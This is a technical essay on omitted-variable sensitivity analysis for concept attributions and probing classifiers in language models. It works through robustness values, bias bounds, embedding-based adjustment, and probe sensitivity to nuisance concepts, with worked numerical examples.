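An invented example with known effects shows how to interpret RV. Let D and Z be two concepts with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let the output be

Y = 0.2D + 0.6Z + noise

with enough noise to give Y a variance of 1 as well. D and Z together account for 0.04 + 0.36 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.52 of that variance, so the noise accounts for 0.48.

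A researcher who measures only D estimates its effect as 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. D alone explains 0.5² = 0.25 of the variance in Y, so f² = 0.25/0.75 = 0.333 and RV = ½(√(0.111 + 1.333) − 0.333) = 0.43. This looks reassuring, since few concepts explain 43% of the remaining variance in both the target and the output.

Z is below that threshold. It explains u = 0.5² = 0.25 of the variance in D. After accounting for D, the variance in Y is 0.75, and adding Z lowers it to 0.48, so v = 0.27/0.75 = 0.36. The bias is √(0.36 × 0.25/0.75) × √0.75 = 0.3. Being below the robustness value (RV) guarantees only that the effect of D is positive, and 0.3 of the estimated 0.5, or 60%, is spurious. To test the size of the effect, a researcher can replace f with a fraction of it. The threshold for halving the estimate uses half of f, so f² = 0.333/4 = 0.083 and the RV is 0.25, which Z meets.

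### Unmeasured features explain all of a model's remaining output

RV treats the two strengths as equal for convenience. Cinelli and Hazlett also propose an extreme scenario, in which hidden factors explain all the remaining variance in the outcome. With v = 1, the bias cancels the estimate when u/(1 − u) = f², or

u = f² / (1 + f²)

This extreme-scenario value equals the partial R² of D with Y. For the concept with a t-statistic of 20, it is 0.04/1.04 = 0.038. A correlation of about 0.2 between the hidden factors and the target would erase the finding.

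Cinelli and Hazlett consider this scenario too conservative in most circumstances, and suggest also trying lower values of v, such as 0.75 and 0.5. Lower values make sense for people's attitudes, which partly reflect chance and measurement error. They also make sense for the human star ratings in the restaurant data, because no rating received a majority of the five votes for 12% of the texts.

A trained model's scores, by contrast, are a fixed function of the input, so the same review always produces the same scores, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. If two reviews have the same concept labels but different scores, something else in the text must account for the difference. It may be a concept that nobody labelled, the strength of the praise, or an interaction between two labelled concepts, such as a rude waiter mattering more when the food is also bad. Together, these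 unmeasured features explain all the remaining variance, so v = 1. This makes the extreme-scenario value a natural default for concept attributions. The only remaining unknown is how closely the unmeasured part of the output is related to the target concept.

That question concerns all the unmeasured features together, as the example with D and Z shows. If Y is a model's output, the "noise" must consist of other features of the text that are unrelated to D and Z. The unmeasured part of the output is then 0.6Z + noise. Its variance is 0.36 + 0.48 = 0.84 and its covariance with D is 0.3, so u = 0.3²/0.84 = 0.107. With v = 1, the bias is √(0.107/0.893) × √0.75 = 0.3, the same as before. The extreme-scenario value is 0.25, so the estimate keeps its sign by this test too. Z alone has a u of exactly 0.25, and a researcher who compared that figure with the extreme-scenario value would wrongly conclude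 that Z could erase the effect. Including the unrelated features raises the share of the output explained but weakens the connection with D.

### When sampling adds chance

The argument is weaker when the outcome is a sampled answer. Chatbots usually choose each word at random according to the probabilities they compute, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. No feature of the prompt explains that variation, so v can no longer reach 1.

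Survey researchers have a similar problem when everyone in a county has the same exposure but people's opinions differ. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) shows that a county-level confounder can explain only the differences between counties, so the ordinary calculation understates how robust these findings are. Strezhnev's correction divides f² by the share of the remaining variance that lies between counties. In a study of rising sea levels and support for climate policy, that share was 0.32. The correction raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7% and the extreme-scenario value from 0.59% to 1.83%.

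For a language model, each prompt can be treated like a county and its several sampled answers like residents. Suppose the t-statistic of 20 came from sampled answers and half of the remaining variance was chance. Then f² is 0.04/0.5 = 0.08, the extreme-scenario value rises from 0.038 to 0.08/1.08 = 0.074, and RV rises from 0.18 to 0.25. Researchers who can see the model's probabilities can avoid the problem by using them as the outcome. Gao and Chen used the models' scores, so the full argument applies to their experiment.

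### Pseudo-concepts leave the coefficients unchanged

MCCE is meant to correct for hidden concepts. It takes the model's last internal state, which should contain information about everything relevant in the review, and removes whatever the measured concepts can predict by linear regression. The remaining parts, called pseudo-concepts, are uncorrelated with the measured concepts, and MCCE adds them to the regression.

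Adding variables of this kind can't change the coefficients of the measured concepts in a least-squares regression. Strezhnev relies on the same fact when he shows that differences between people in the same county do not affect the estimated effect of a county-level exposure. In the example with D and Z, suppose the method finds the hidden concept perfectly. The part of Z that is uncorrelated with D is Z − 0.5D, and we can rewrite the output as

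0.2D + 0.6Z = 0.5D + 0.6(Z − 0.5D)

The coefficient of D is still 0.5, although its true effect is 0.2. This is because the bias came from the part of Z that overlaps with D, and MCCE removes that part before the regression.

Gao and Chen nevertheless found smaller errors than with the S-Learner, probably because they calculated the S-Learner's effects differently. In the original S-Learner, Abraham and colleagues used the regression to predict the output before and after the change of label, then subtracted one prediction from the other. Gao and Chen subtracted the model's actual output from the regression's prediction after the change, so their S-Learner's estimate includes the regression's error for that review. If the review is unusually harsh in ways the labels miss, the regression will predict too high a score both before and after the change, and the original S-Learner cancels this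 error by subtracting the two predictions.

In the same example, suppose an edit changes D from −1 to +1, so the true change in output is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The original S-Learner predicts 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, an error of 0.6. Gao and Chen's version adds the regression's error for the review, which has a variance of 0.75, so its typical error is √(0.6² + 0.75) = 1.05. If the pseudo-concepts capture everything else in the text, MCCE predicts the review's original score correctly. This removes the regression's error but leaves the bias, so the error falls back to 0.6.

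Gao and Chen's other results suggest that the pseudo-concepts capture most of the rest. When they trained MCCE to predict the human ratings directly, with two concepts hidden, it scored 0.71 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 0.72 for BERT. A comparison with the original S-Learner would show whether any of the improvement comes from better estimates of the effects.

The formula could also mean that MCCE recalculates the pseudo-concepts after changing the label. The estimated effect would then be the coefficient from an ordinary regression on both the labels and the internal state. This could remove the bias if the internal state represented the hidden concept and not the target. But the model computes its output from that state, so the state must also carry the target's influence on the output. Holding the state fixed would therefore push the estimated effect towards zero, even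 if the effect is real.

### Using the label to remove confounding

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, change the concept itself. They study models that first predict concepts from an image, such as the colour of a bird's wing, then use those concepts to predict a label, such as the species. They worry about hidden factors that affect both the image and the concept annotations. In a standard dataset of bird photographs, they could predict 112 of the 312 annotated concepts more accurately from the image than from the species, which may reflect such factors or just noise.

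Bahadori and Heckerman's solution borrows from instrumental variables, a method economists use when they can find something that affects the supposed cause but is unrelated to the confounder. Here, the label plays that role. They replace each concept annotation with its average value for that label, train the model to predict these averages from the image, and then predict the label from the model's output. In tests on artificial data, their method came closer to the true concepts than ordinary training did. With enough data, it recovered them fully when the hidden factor and the label affected the concepts in completely separate ways.

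This procedure can remove bias, which adding uncorrelated variables cannot do, but only if the hidden factor is independent of the label. In restaurant reviews it almost certainly is not. A diner's mood affects both the remarks about the service and the star rating, so averaging by star rating would keep the mood's influence. Averaging would also make the concepts hard to tell apart, because with only five ratings, the adjusted versions of food and service would each take only five values, and both would presumably rise with the rating. The bird data may have a similar problem, because seabirds tend to appear against water, which makes the background related to the species.

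### Judging strength by leaving out a known concept

Researchers often use benchmarking to judge whether a hidden concept could plausibly reach a threshold such as 0.18. They leave out a concept they have measured, calculate how much it explains, and ask whether a hidden one could be equally strong. In the Darfur study, Cinelli and Hazlett used gender as the benchmark because the attackers could see it and targeted women for sexual violence. A hidden factor as strong as gender would leave 77% of the estimated effect, and one three times as strong would leave 32%.

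Cinelli and Hazlett show that using the measured concept's partial R² values as the hidden concept's can mislead, even if the two concepts are unrelated. The regression holds the target fixed, and two unrelated concepts that are both correlated with the target become correlated with each other once the target is fixed. Cinelli and Hazlett's bounds account for this.

To see how much difference it makes, suppose the researcher has measured Z and correctly estimates the effect of D as 0.2. Suppose also that a second hidden concept, unrelated to Z, explains half as much variance in both D and Y as Z does. The obvious method for checking whether this concept could overturn the finding is to halve Z's values, giving u = 0.125 and v = 0.18. The ratio s(Y)/s(D) is √0.48/√0.75 = 0.8, so the bias is √(0.18 × 0.125/0.875) × 0.8 = 0.13. By this method, the estimate would fall to 0.07 and remain positive.

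The correct calculation has to measure the second concept's strength after accounting for Z. Z already explains a quarter of the variance in D, so the second concept explains u = 0.125/0.75 = 0.167 of what is left. With D fixed, the two concepts have a correlation of −0.218. The second concept's correlation with Y is √0.18 = 0.424 before accounting for Z, and Z's is 0.6. In the worst case, therefore,

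v = (0.424 + 0.6 × 0.218)² / ((1 − 0.36) × (1 − 0.218²)) = 0.51

The bias is √(0.51 × 0.167/0.833) × 0.8 = 0.25, and the estimate falls to −0.05. So the finding is robust under one method but not the other. Freidling and Zhao, who also use a corrected method, report that, in their experience, the choice of method usually doesn't change the conclusion. It matters more when the measured concept is strongly related to the target, as Z is here.

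Economists also disagree about what "equally strong" should mean. Many use a ratio that Emily Oster proposed in 2019, which compares how strongly the hidden and the measured variables are related to the supposed cause. They treat a result as robust if only a ratio above 1 would erase it. According to *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022), earlier methods of this kind can give the wrong answer when the measured variables are correlated with the hidden ones. Such correlation is normal in text, as with food and service in the reviews.

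Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, propose a test for such ratios. If half of a long list of variables is hidden at random, the hidden half is on average as important as the measured half, so a sensible ratio should approach 1 as the list grows. It should be above 1 if more than half are hidden and below 1 if fewer are. They prove that Oster's ratio fails both requirements and can approach any number when the hidden and measured variables are correlated. The ratios that Cinelli and Hazlett use meet both. Diegert and colleagues do not believe that researchers choose their variables at random, but they argue that a ratio that fails in this simple case is unlikely to do better in a realistic one.

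Gao and Chen's experiment follows the same design. They hid each pair of the four concepts in turn, which covers all six ways of hiding half the list. Four concepts are too few to test a claim about long lists, but the edited reviews allow each effect to be measured directly, which economic data usually do not. For every hidden pair, a researcher could calculate the bounds from the two remaining concepts and check whether those bounds contain the effect measured from the edits, but Gao and Chen reported only the average errors. Even a successful check would apply only to hidden concepts that resemble food, service, noise and ambiance, and a model may also respond to a review's length or spelling.

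## Effects of wording when the rest of the text is only approximated

Researchers can label only the target concept and represent the rest of the text numerically, using word counts or an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a passage. In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025) use such representations to estimate how one attribute of a text affects its readers, and to put an upper limit on how wrong the estimate could be because of what the representation misses.

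### The isolated effect and its estimator

Funny film scripts tend to be optimistic too, so if audiences prefer them, the preference may be partly for the optimism. Lin and colleagues call the combined difference the natural effect. The isolated effect is the average change in readers' responses when the attribute goes from absent to present and the rest of the text keeps the same distribution:

τ = E[Y(1, C) − Y(0, C)]

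Here Y is the response, 1 and 0 mean the attribute is present or absent, and C is the rest of the text. Readers are assumed to get texts at random, as paid annotators usually do, so only the rest of the text can confound the effect.

The estimator has five steps:

1. Compute a representation of each text.
2. Train an outcome model to predict the response from the attribute and the representation.
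3. Train a classifier to estimate, from the representation alone, the probability p that the text has the attribute.
4. For each text, predict the response with and without the attribute, and average the differences.
5. Correct this average with the outcome model's errors, giving each text a weight of 1/p if it has the attribute and −1/(1 − p) if it lacks it.

The weights compensate for how rare the attribute is among similar texts. If only one in ten texts of some kind has it, that one counts ten times. The estimate is unbiased if either the outcome model or the weights are correct given the full text. But both will be wrong if the representation omits something that affects the response and is correlated with the attribute.

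### A bound from the general theory of omitted variables

The limit on the bias comes from Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, who extend the formula for omitted variable bias from linear regression to flexible machine-learning models. Let g be the best outcome model and α the weights a researcher would have with the full text, and let g′ and α′ be their counterparts based on the representation. The bias is then exactly

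bias = E[(g − g′)(α − α′)]

An omission therefore does harm only if it causes errors in both the predictions and the weights, and the two errors tend to occur together. An average product like this can't exceed the product of the errors' typical sizes, so

bias² ≤ E(g − g′)² × E(α − α′)²

Neither term on the right is observable, but each is a multiple of something that is. Let σ² be the mean squared error of the outcome model and ν² the mean squared weight. Let C_Y² be the share of σ² that the omitted text would explain, so the first term is C_Y²σ². The weight α′ is the average of α over texts that look the same in the representation, so the second term is simply the increase in the mean squared weight from using the full text. If C_D² is that increase as a proportion of ν², the second term is C_D²ν², and

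bias² ≤ σ²ν²C_Y²C_D²

Researchers can estimate σ and ν from their data but have to make assumptions about C_Y and C_D. The partial R² formula for linear regression is a special case of the bound. The bound also assumes the worst case, in which the two errors have a correlation of 1. In Chernozhukov and colleagues' main example, on American retirement savings, no measured variable produced a correlation above one half.

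### Two robustness values on different scales

Lin and colleagues define the robustness value as |τ/(σν)|, the level C_Y × C_D must reach before the bias can cancel the estimate. It has no upper limit, whereas Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value is a share of variance between 0 and 1. In a linear regression, Lin and colleagues' value is the quantity f from which Cinelli and Hazlett calculate theirs. A value of 0.2 on Lin and colleagues' scale is 0.18 on Cinelli and Hazlett's, but 1 becomes 0.62 and 2 becomes 0.83.

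Chernozhukov and colleagues use the second scale and also allow for sampling error. They estimate that access to a 401(k), an employer savings plan, raises people's net financial assets by $7,949. A hidden factor with C_Y² = 0.04 and C_D² = 0.03 could bias this estimate by up to $4,516, which implies that σν is 4,516/√(0.04 × 0.03), or about 130,000. Lin and colleagues' formula would give 7,949/130,000 = 0.061, which converts to 0.059. The published value is lower, at 0.045, because Chernozhukov and colleagues ask when the confidence interval would reach zero, which happens before the estimate does.

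Lin and colleagues also use their robustness value to compare different representations of the same texts, but a representation that gives a biased estimate can have a higher value than one that gives the correct estimate. In the earlier example with D and Z, the true effect of D is 0.2. Leaving out Z gives an estimate of 0.5 with σν = 0.87, for a robustness value of 0.58. Including Z gives the correct estimate, 0.2, with σν = 0.80 and a robustness value of 0.25. The biased estimate has more than twice the robustness value because the bias made the estimate larger.

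### Fidelity against overlap

Lin and colleagues call σ² the fidelity metric and ν² the overlap metric, and lower is better for both. A richer representation usually improves fidelity but worsens overlap, because it better predicts both the response and whether the text has the attribute.

When the effect is an average over all the texts, ν² is the average of 1/(p(1 − p)). If the classifier does no better than a coin toss, this is 4. If p is 0.9 or 0.1 for every text, it is 11, and if p is 0.99 or 0.01, it is 101. From the first case to the last, ν grows fivefold, and so does the limit on the bias if σ, C_Y and C_D stay the same. A few texts with very large weights also come to dominate the estimate, which makes it noisy. If p reaches 0 or 1, there are no comparable texts left and the effect can't be estimated at all, as happens in some datasets used to train probes.

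Lin and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that p stays strictly between 0 and 1, because every representation leaves something out. That is weak protection against p reaching 0 or 1, because the attribute is part of the text and a good enough embedding of the whole text will reveal it. The estimator needs a representation of everything except the attribute, but embeddings do not separate the attribute from the rest of the text.

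### Helpful votes and weight-loss drugs

Lin and colleagues first tested the method on 5,000 Amazon reviews with an invented outcome, so they knew the true effects. They generated each review's number of "helpful" votes from ten categories of words, such as internet slang and words about the home, and added noise. They treated one category as the target and gave the estimator between two and nine of the others.

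With more categories, fidelity improved, overlap worsened, the robustness value rose, and the estimates generally moved closer to the truth. For several targets, though, going from two categories to about five brought the estimate no closer.

In a second version, the votes depended nonlinearly on the categories. For internet slang, the robustness value stayed about the same up to six categories and then fell sharply, just as the estimate began to drift from the truth. Although the fall coincided with the error, the robustness value was designed to measure sensitivity to missing variables. With all nine categories included, nothing that affects the votes is missing, so the remaining error must come from the difficulty of estimating with extreme weights.

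The second test used about 5,000 Reddit posts by people taking semaglutide or tirzepatide, two weight-loss drugs. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their starting weight. The benchmark was a clinical trial that compared the drugs, but its patients had type 2 diabetes, so the effect among Reddit users may differ. The team compared eleven representations of the posts, including word lists, embeddings and seven facts that GPT-3.5 had extracted from each.

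All the 95% confidence intervals included both the trial's result and zero. Going by the estimates alone, the robustness value followed the true error loosely at best. SenteCon-Empath, which scores a text on a list of word categories with the help of a language model, came closest to the trial and had one of the two highest robustness values. The GPT-3.5 facts had the other, but their estimate was too low. An embedding called MiniLM came second closest to the trial with only a middling robustness value. Several representations had a negative estimate of ν², which is impossible for an average of squares and leaves the robustness value undefined. Compressing two large embeddings to 200 numbers each moved their estimates from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it.

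To judge whether the SenteCon-Empath estimate was robust in absolute terms, the team removed one relevant word category at a time and measured the loss in explanatory power. They also masked the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss". A hidden factor as strong as any of the removed or masked items would have left the estimate positive, but sampling error alone could explain the positive estimate. Under Chernozhukov and colleagues' definition, an estimate whose confidence interval already contains zero has a robustness value of zero.

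The main analysis also has a problem because it used unmasked posts, which name the drug and contain the weight-loss information from which the outcome was derived. Lin and colleagues discarded three further GPT-3.5 facts because they revealed the weight loss, but an embedding of the whole post can contain the same information. Adjusting for the drug's name violates overlap, and adjusting for the outcome pulls the estimated effect towards zero.

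### When a model gives the response

Interpretability researchers would replace the readers with a model, so the outcome would be, for instance, the star rating the model predicts. Because the model's output depends only on the text, they no longer need random assignment. The bound stays the same, but its terms have different meanings.

Lin and colleagues' robustness values for readers and models are not comparable. Suppose σ² is 1 for readers and disagreement between them accounts for 0.75 of it. The omitted text can then explain at most a quarter, so C_Y is at most 0.5. A model that responds to the same features without any randomness has σ² = 0.25 and C_Y = 1, for the same reason that v was 1 in the restaurant regressions. The product σC_Y is 0.5 in both cases, so the potential for bias is the same. But σ is half as large for the model, which doubles its robustness value. With an effect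 of 0.3 stars and ν = 2.5, the value is 0.12 for the readers and 0.24 for the model.

With C_Y fixed at 1, the model's 0.24 is a threshold for C_D alone, so the omitted text could erase the effect if it raised the mean squared weight by 0.24², or about 6%.

Using the model's own final activations as the representation would bring σ close to zero. But holding them fixed would also push the estimate of even a large effect towards zero, as with the restaurant reviews.

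A model can also depend on an attribute that has no effect on people. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a network trained without some variable absorbs whatever part of that variable's effect it can predict from its input. For example, a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans may give higher scores to male-looking brains because men in the training data misuse alcohol more often for social reasons. An attribution that reports this dependence correctly describes the network, even though the dependence would bias a study of how brains relate to alcohol misuse. So confounding in a model's training data does not by itself make an attribution wrong. That happens only if concepts are confounded in the texts used to test the model.

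### Measuring what an embedding loses

Improving an embedding's predictions of the response does not always reduce the bias, because the bias also depends on what the embedding has discarded about the attribute. Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024) faced this problem in *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* when using a model trained on 24 million résumés to compare the wages of men and women with the same job history. The model could drop a detail that hardly affects wages but differs greatly between men and women. They therefore trained it to reduce the bias directly, which gave better estimates in tests with partly simulated data.

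Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, tested how well adjusting for an embedding of a text substitutes for adjusting for the text itself. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 3,000 newsgroup posts and had it write a reader's comment and a newsletter summary of each one in separate runs, so the comment and summary could share only what came from the post. Their sentiment scores had a correlation of 0.516, which a perfect adjustment for the post would have reduced to zero. Adjusting for two standard embeddings, one at a time, reduced it only to 0.215 and 0.232. Adjusting for Qwen's own activations, averaged over the prompt, worked no better.

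Thams and Lundborg prove that the correlation left over in such a case is

|λ| × √(R²₁ × R²₂)

where R²₁ and R²₂ are the shares of the remaining variance in the two scores that the full post would explain, and λ is the correlation between the two parts that the embedding missed. By having Qwen write 20 more comments and summaries for every post, they could estimate all three. Across the embeddings, λ was between 0.64 and 0.72. For the better embedding, this implies that the square root was between 0.215/0.72 = 0.30 and 0.215/0.64 = 0.34, so the embedding missed about a third of the remaining variance.

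The loss would have been hard to detect without the repeated runs. Adding a richer embedding revealed almost none of it, partly because larger regressions have more estimation error. A researcher who saw that a second embedding made little difference might wrongly conclude that the first was good enough. Assuming the worst case, λ = 1, was safe but detected only the strongest real associations.

Sampling many answers to the same prompt would let Lin and colleagues determine C_Y, because it shows how much of the variation in the answers depends on the text. It would give no information about C_D, because the attribute is part of the prompt and stays the same in every sample.

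### Sparse autoencoder features as covariates

The embeddings may contain the necessary information in a form that ordinary regressions cannot use. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents an embedding or a set of activations as a list of features, only some of which are active for any one text. It learns these features without labels, and many of them match recognisable topics. Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, tested whether the features make better control variables than the original embeddings.

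Zhong and colleagues simulated a treatment with a true effect of 2 and let the topic of a text influence both the treatment and the outcome. They tested two estimators, which used the texts but not the topics. Double machine learning combines an outcome model with a treatment classifier, much as Lin and colleagues' estimator does. Matching compares only texts whose features fall in the same ranges. Zhong and colleagues used 128 features and also tried a smaller selection that predicted the treatment about as well. The table gives the average bias.

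| Hidden topics | No adjustment | Embedding, double machine learning | Features, double machine learning | All features, matching | Selected features, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers or not | 0.153 | 0.187 | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| Religion or not | 0.087 | 0.120 | 0.029 | 0.006 | 0.039 |
| Computers, religion or other | 0.157 | 0.191 | 0.054 | 0.021 | 0.027 |
| Five subjects of EU law | 0.286 | 0.291 | 0.132 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

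Adjusting for the embedding gave worse estimates than not adjusting. The autoencoder features came from the same embeddings, so the embeddings contained the needed information, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that their simple regressions failed to extract it. Even when adjusting for the features, the confidence intervals from double machine learning never contained the true effect.

Matching on all the features had little bias, and its intervals contained the truth 91 to 95% of the time, but it discarded nearly all the data. For the computer topic, it kept 0.29% of the treated texts, or fewer than 50 posts, since at most 88% of the 18,331 posts were treated on average. Matching on selected features raised the share kept to 15%, but the intervals then contained the truth only 65% of the time. For EU law, matching on selected features still kept less than 1%. The trade-off between fidelity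 and overlap therefore remains, although the features make it less severe.

The features can be given names, unlike the numbers in an embedding. For example, one that the procedure often selected responds to Bible references. A researcher could leave out such a feature to judge how strong a hidden concept might be. But the number of selected features varied from 22 to 109 between runs with three classes, probably because many features encode the same topic. Leaving out one of them would change little, since the others would still encode the topic. For this reason, *Sense and Sensitivity Analysis* (Veitch and Zaveri, 2020) recommends leaving out related variables as a group. Lin and colleagues removed "exercise" and "movement" separately, so their benchmarks may understate the effect a missing topic could have.

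## Equally accurate probes that respond differently to a second concept

Like the harmfulness probe, a probe can be highly accurate on held-out texts even when its score depends on a second concept. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) measured this dependence directly by editing texts to change the second concept, called the nuisance, while leaving the target concept unchanged. This method measures the strength of one named concept, whereas the bounds in earlier sections give how strong an unnamed concept would need to be to overturn a finding.

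### Detecting an absent concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma raised this concern in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022). They trained the language model RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradictions often contain negation words such as "never", so they left out training examples with such words to give the model no reason to rely on negation. They then trained a probe to detect negation from the model's internal state. When negation and contradiction were unrelated in the probe's training data, the probe was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose as they made the two labels agree more often, because the probe was detecting contradiction.

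Kumar and colleagues also proved that a probe can rely on a correlated concept even when this doesn't improve its accuracy. Common training methods favour a wide margin between the probe's cut-off and the nearest examples. Suppose the target's own feature is +1 or −1 in hard examples and +3 or −3 in easy ones. A second feature, always +1 or −1, has the same sign as the target in the hard examples and the opposite sign in the easy ones. A probe that uses only the target's feature classifies every example correctly, with a margin of 1. Weighting both features equally is just as accurate but widens the margin to about 1.41, which is (1 + 1)/√2 for the hard examples and (3 − 1)/√2 for the easy ones. Training for the widest margin therefore gives the second feature as much weight as the first.

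Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained image probes without any pictures of the target, and these probes fit this account. Their directions had an average cosine of 0.62 with those of the ordinary probes, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Probes for sinks and toilets, two concepts that occur in similar scenes, had a cosine of 0.44 with each other.

Correlation also makes it hard to define where a concept is. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The verb then reveals the number, so a method that removes all information about number from the activations must also remove the information about which verb it is. To avoid this, they combine the number component from one context with the remaining components from another, which makes the two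 independent before measuring them.

### Why accuracy misses the nuisance

Klein uses two scores to illustrate the problem. Let T be 1 if a text has the target concept and 0 if not, and define N the same way for the nuisance concept. One score is T, and the other is T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. The second score is at least 1 for every text with the target and at most α for every text without it, so all the positive texts rank above all the negative ones, whatever the value of α. Both scores therefore have a perfect AUROC of 1, where AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive text above a random negative one.

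Even an α above 1 is hard to detect when the concepts are correlated. Suppose half the texts have the target, and the nuisance agrees with it in a share ρ of each class. The probe misranks a pair only when the positive text lacks the nuisance and the negative text has it. At ρ = 0.9, each of these kinds of text makes up a tenth of its class, so at most one pair in a hundred is misranked. AUROC therefore stays at 0.99 even if α is 100 and the target barely affects the probe's output. At ρ = 0.5, a quarter of the pairs are misranked and AUROC falls to 0.75.

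The average scores have the same problem. They are 1 + αρ for texts with the target and α(1 − ρ) for texts without it, so the gap between the classes is

1 + α(2ρ − 1)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, the gap is 1.4, of which 0.4 comes from the nuisance. A researcher who has not measured the nuisance sees only the total and cannot tell how much of it the nuisance contributes.

Klein's main measure, here called nuisance sensitivity, is the average change in the score when an edit changes only the nuisance, divided by the gap between the classes in decorrelated test data. In such data 2ρ − 1 is zero, so the gap is 1 and the sensitivity of T + αN is α. Sensitivity therefore measures the nuisance's strength, with a natural threshold at 1, where changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target does. Above 1, a negative text with the nuisance scores higher than a positive text without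 it.

### Four pairs of concepts

Klein tested four pairs of target and nuisance:

- In restaurant reviews from CEBaB, the target is the opinion of the service and the nuisance is the opinion of the food. The edits are the ones crowdworkers had already written.
- In short biographies, the target is whether the person is a surgeon or a nurse and the nuisance is gender. A language model swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first names.
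- In Amazon reviews, the target is negative sentiment and the nuisance is negation. A typical edit turns "doesn't work" into "fails".
- In a second test on Amazon reviews, the nuisance is the first person. Here an edit might turn "Would recommend" into "I would recommend".

The probes used activations from two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, taken at seven depths and averaged over each text. They came from four families. A difference-of-means probe uses the direction from the average negative text to the average positive one. Logistic regression fits the weights that best predict the label, and partial least squares combines a few directions that vary strongly with the label. These three families don't use nuisance labels, and with various settings they gave 70 probes for each pair of concepts and each model. The fourth family removes the nuisance's directions from the activations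 before fitting a logistic regression, and added another 35. Klein trained every probe on samples of 2,000 texts in which target and nuisance agreed 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

Two other language models judged each original and its edited version, shown in random order, without being told which was which or what should have changed. Klein kept an edit only if both judges reported that the target was unchanged and that there were no major side effects or loss of fluency. The nuisance also had to change. A word list confirmed this for the Amazon reviews, and the judges confirmed it for the rest. This left 93% of the biography edits but only 41% of the restaurant edits (86 pairs). For comparison, placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms.

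The restaurant data also had human labels, which Klein used to check the judges. According to those labels, 94% of the accepted edits were correct, compared with 83% of all the edits judged. But the judges also rejected half of the correct edits.

### The spread among equivalent probes

The table shows results for probes trained at 90% agreement without nuisance labels. Klein counts a probe as equivalent to the best one if the 90% confidence interval for their difference in AUROC lies within 0.01 of zero.

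| Target and nuisance | Model | Best AUROC | Equivalent probes | Their nuisance sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | Qwen | 0.966 | 9 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| Service, food | Gemma | 0.979 | 8 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Occupation, gender | Qwen | 0.998 | 65 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Occupation, gender | Gemma | 0.998 | 61 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Sentiment, negation | Qwen | 0.992 | 45 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Sentiment, negation | Gemma | 0.994 | 60 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
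| Sentiment, first person | Qwen | 0.993 | 27 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Sentiment, first person | Gemma | 0.994 | 49 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

With Qwen, rewriting what a review says about the food moved the "service" score more than half the way from one service class to the other, and for one probe 83% of the way. The median placebo edit moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06. If the two concepts' effects add up, a probe with a sensitivity of 0.83 has an apparent gap between service classes of 1 + 0.83 × 0.8 = 1.66 at ρ = 0.9, and food accounts for 0.66/1.66, or 40%, of it. For a sensitivity of 0.54, the share is 30%. In the biographies, gender accounts for 7% to 25% of the gap, depending on the probe, even though the probes are almost equally accurate.

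The restaurant probes did much worse on reviews in which service and food disagreed. Among Qwen probes whose overall AUROC was within 0.01 of the best, AUROC on these reviews was between 0.44 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Pairs of these reviews make up only 1% of the pairs that AUROC compares, so ranking them at chance lowers the overall AUROC by only 0.005.

Testing whether the score responds to the target would not distinguish these probes either. Across all levels of training correlation, edits to the service shifted the score of every restaurant probe close to the best by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, while these probes' sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

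Accuracy is clearly an unreliable guide to nuisance sensitivity, even among probes that differ more widely in accuracy. Among probes within 0.05 of the best AUROC, Klein found rank correlations between accuracy and nuisance sensitivity from −0.61 to +0.38. More accurate probes were less sensitive to food in the restaurant reviews, but more sensitive to gender in the biographies. The evidence that higher accuracy ever goes with greater sensitivity is thin. It comes mainly from Gemma, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.60, while the interval for Qwen includes zero.

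### The source is the probe's training data

Probes were more sensitive to the nuisance concept when it was more strongly correlated with the target concept in the training data. For Qwen probes within 0.01 of the best AUROC, sensitivity to food was 0.02 to 0.28 at 50% agreement, 0.15 to 0.54 at 70% and 0.46 to 0.89 at 90%. Sensitivity to gender rose from between −0.04 and 0.05 to between 0.09 and 0.42. The best AUROC for service also rose, from 0.924 to 0.966, so a researcher who checked only AUROC would have seen the probes improve. AUROC presumably rose because Klein tested each probe at the correlation it was trained on, where information about the food helps predict the service.

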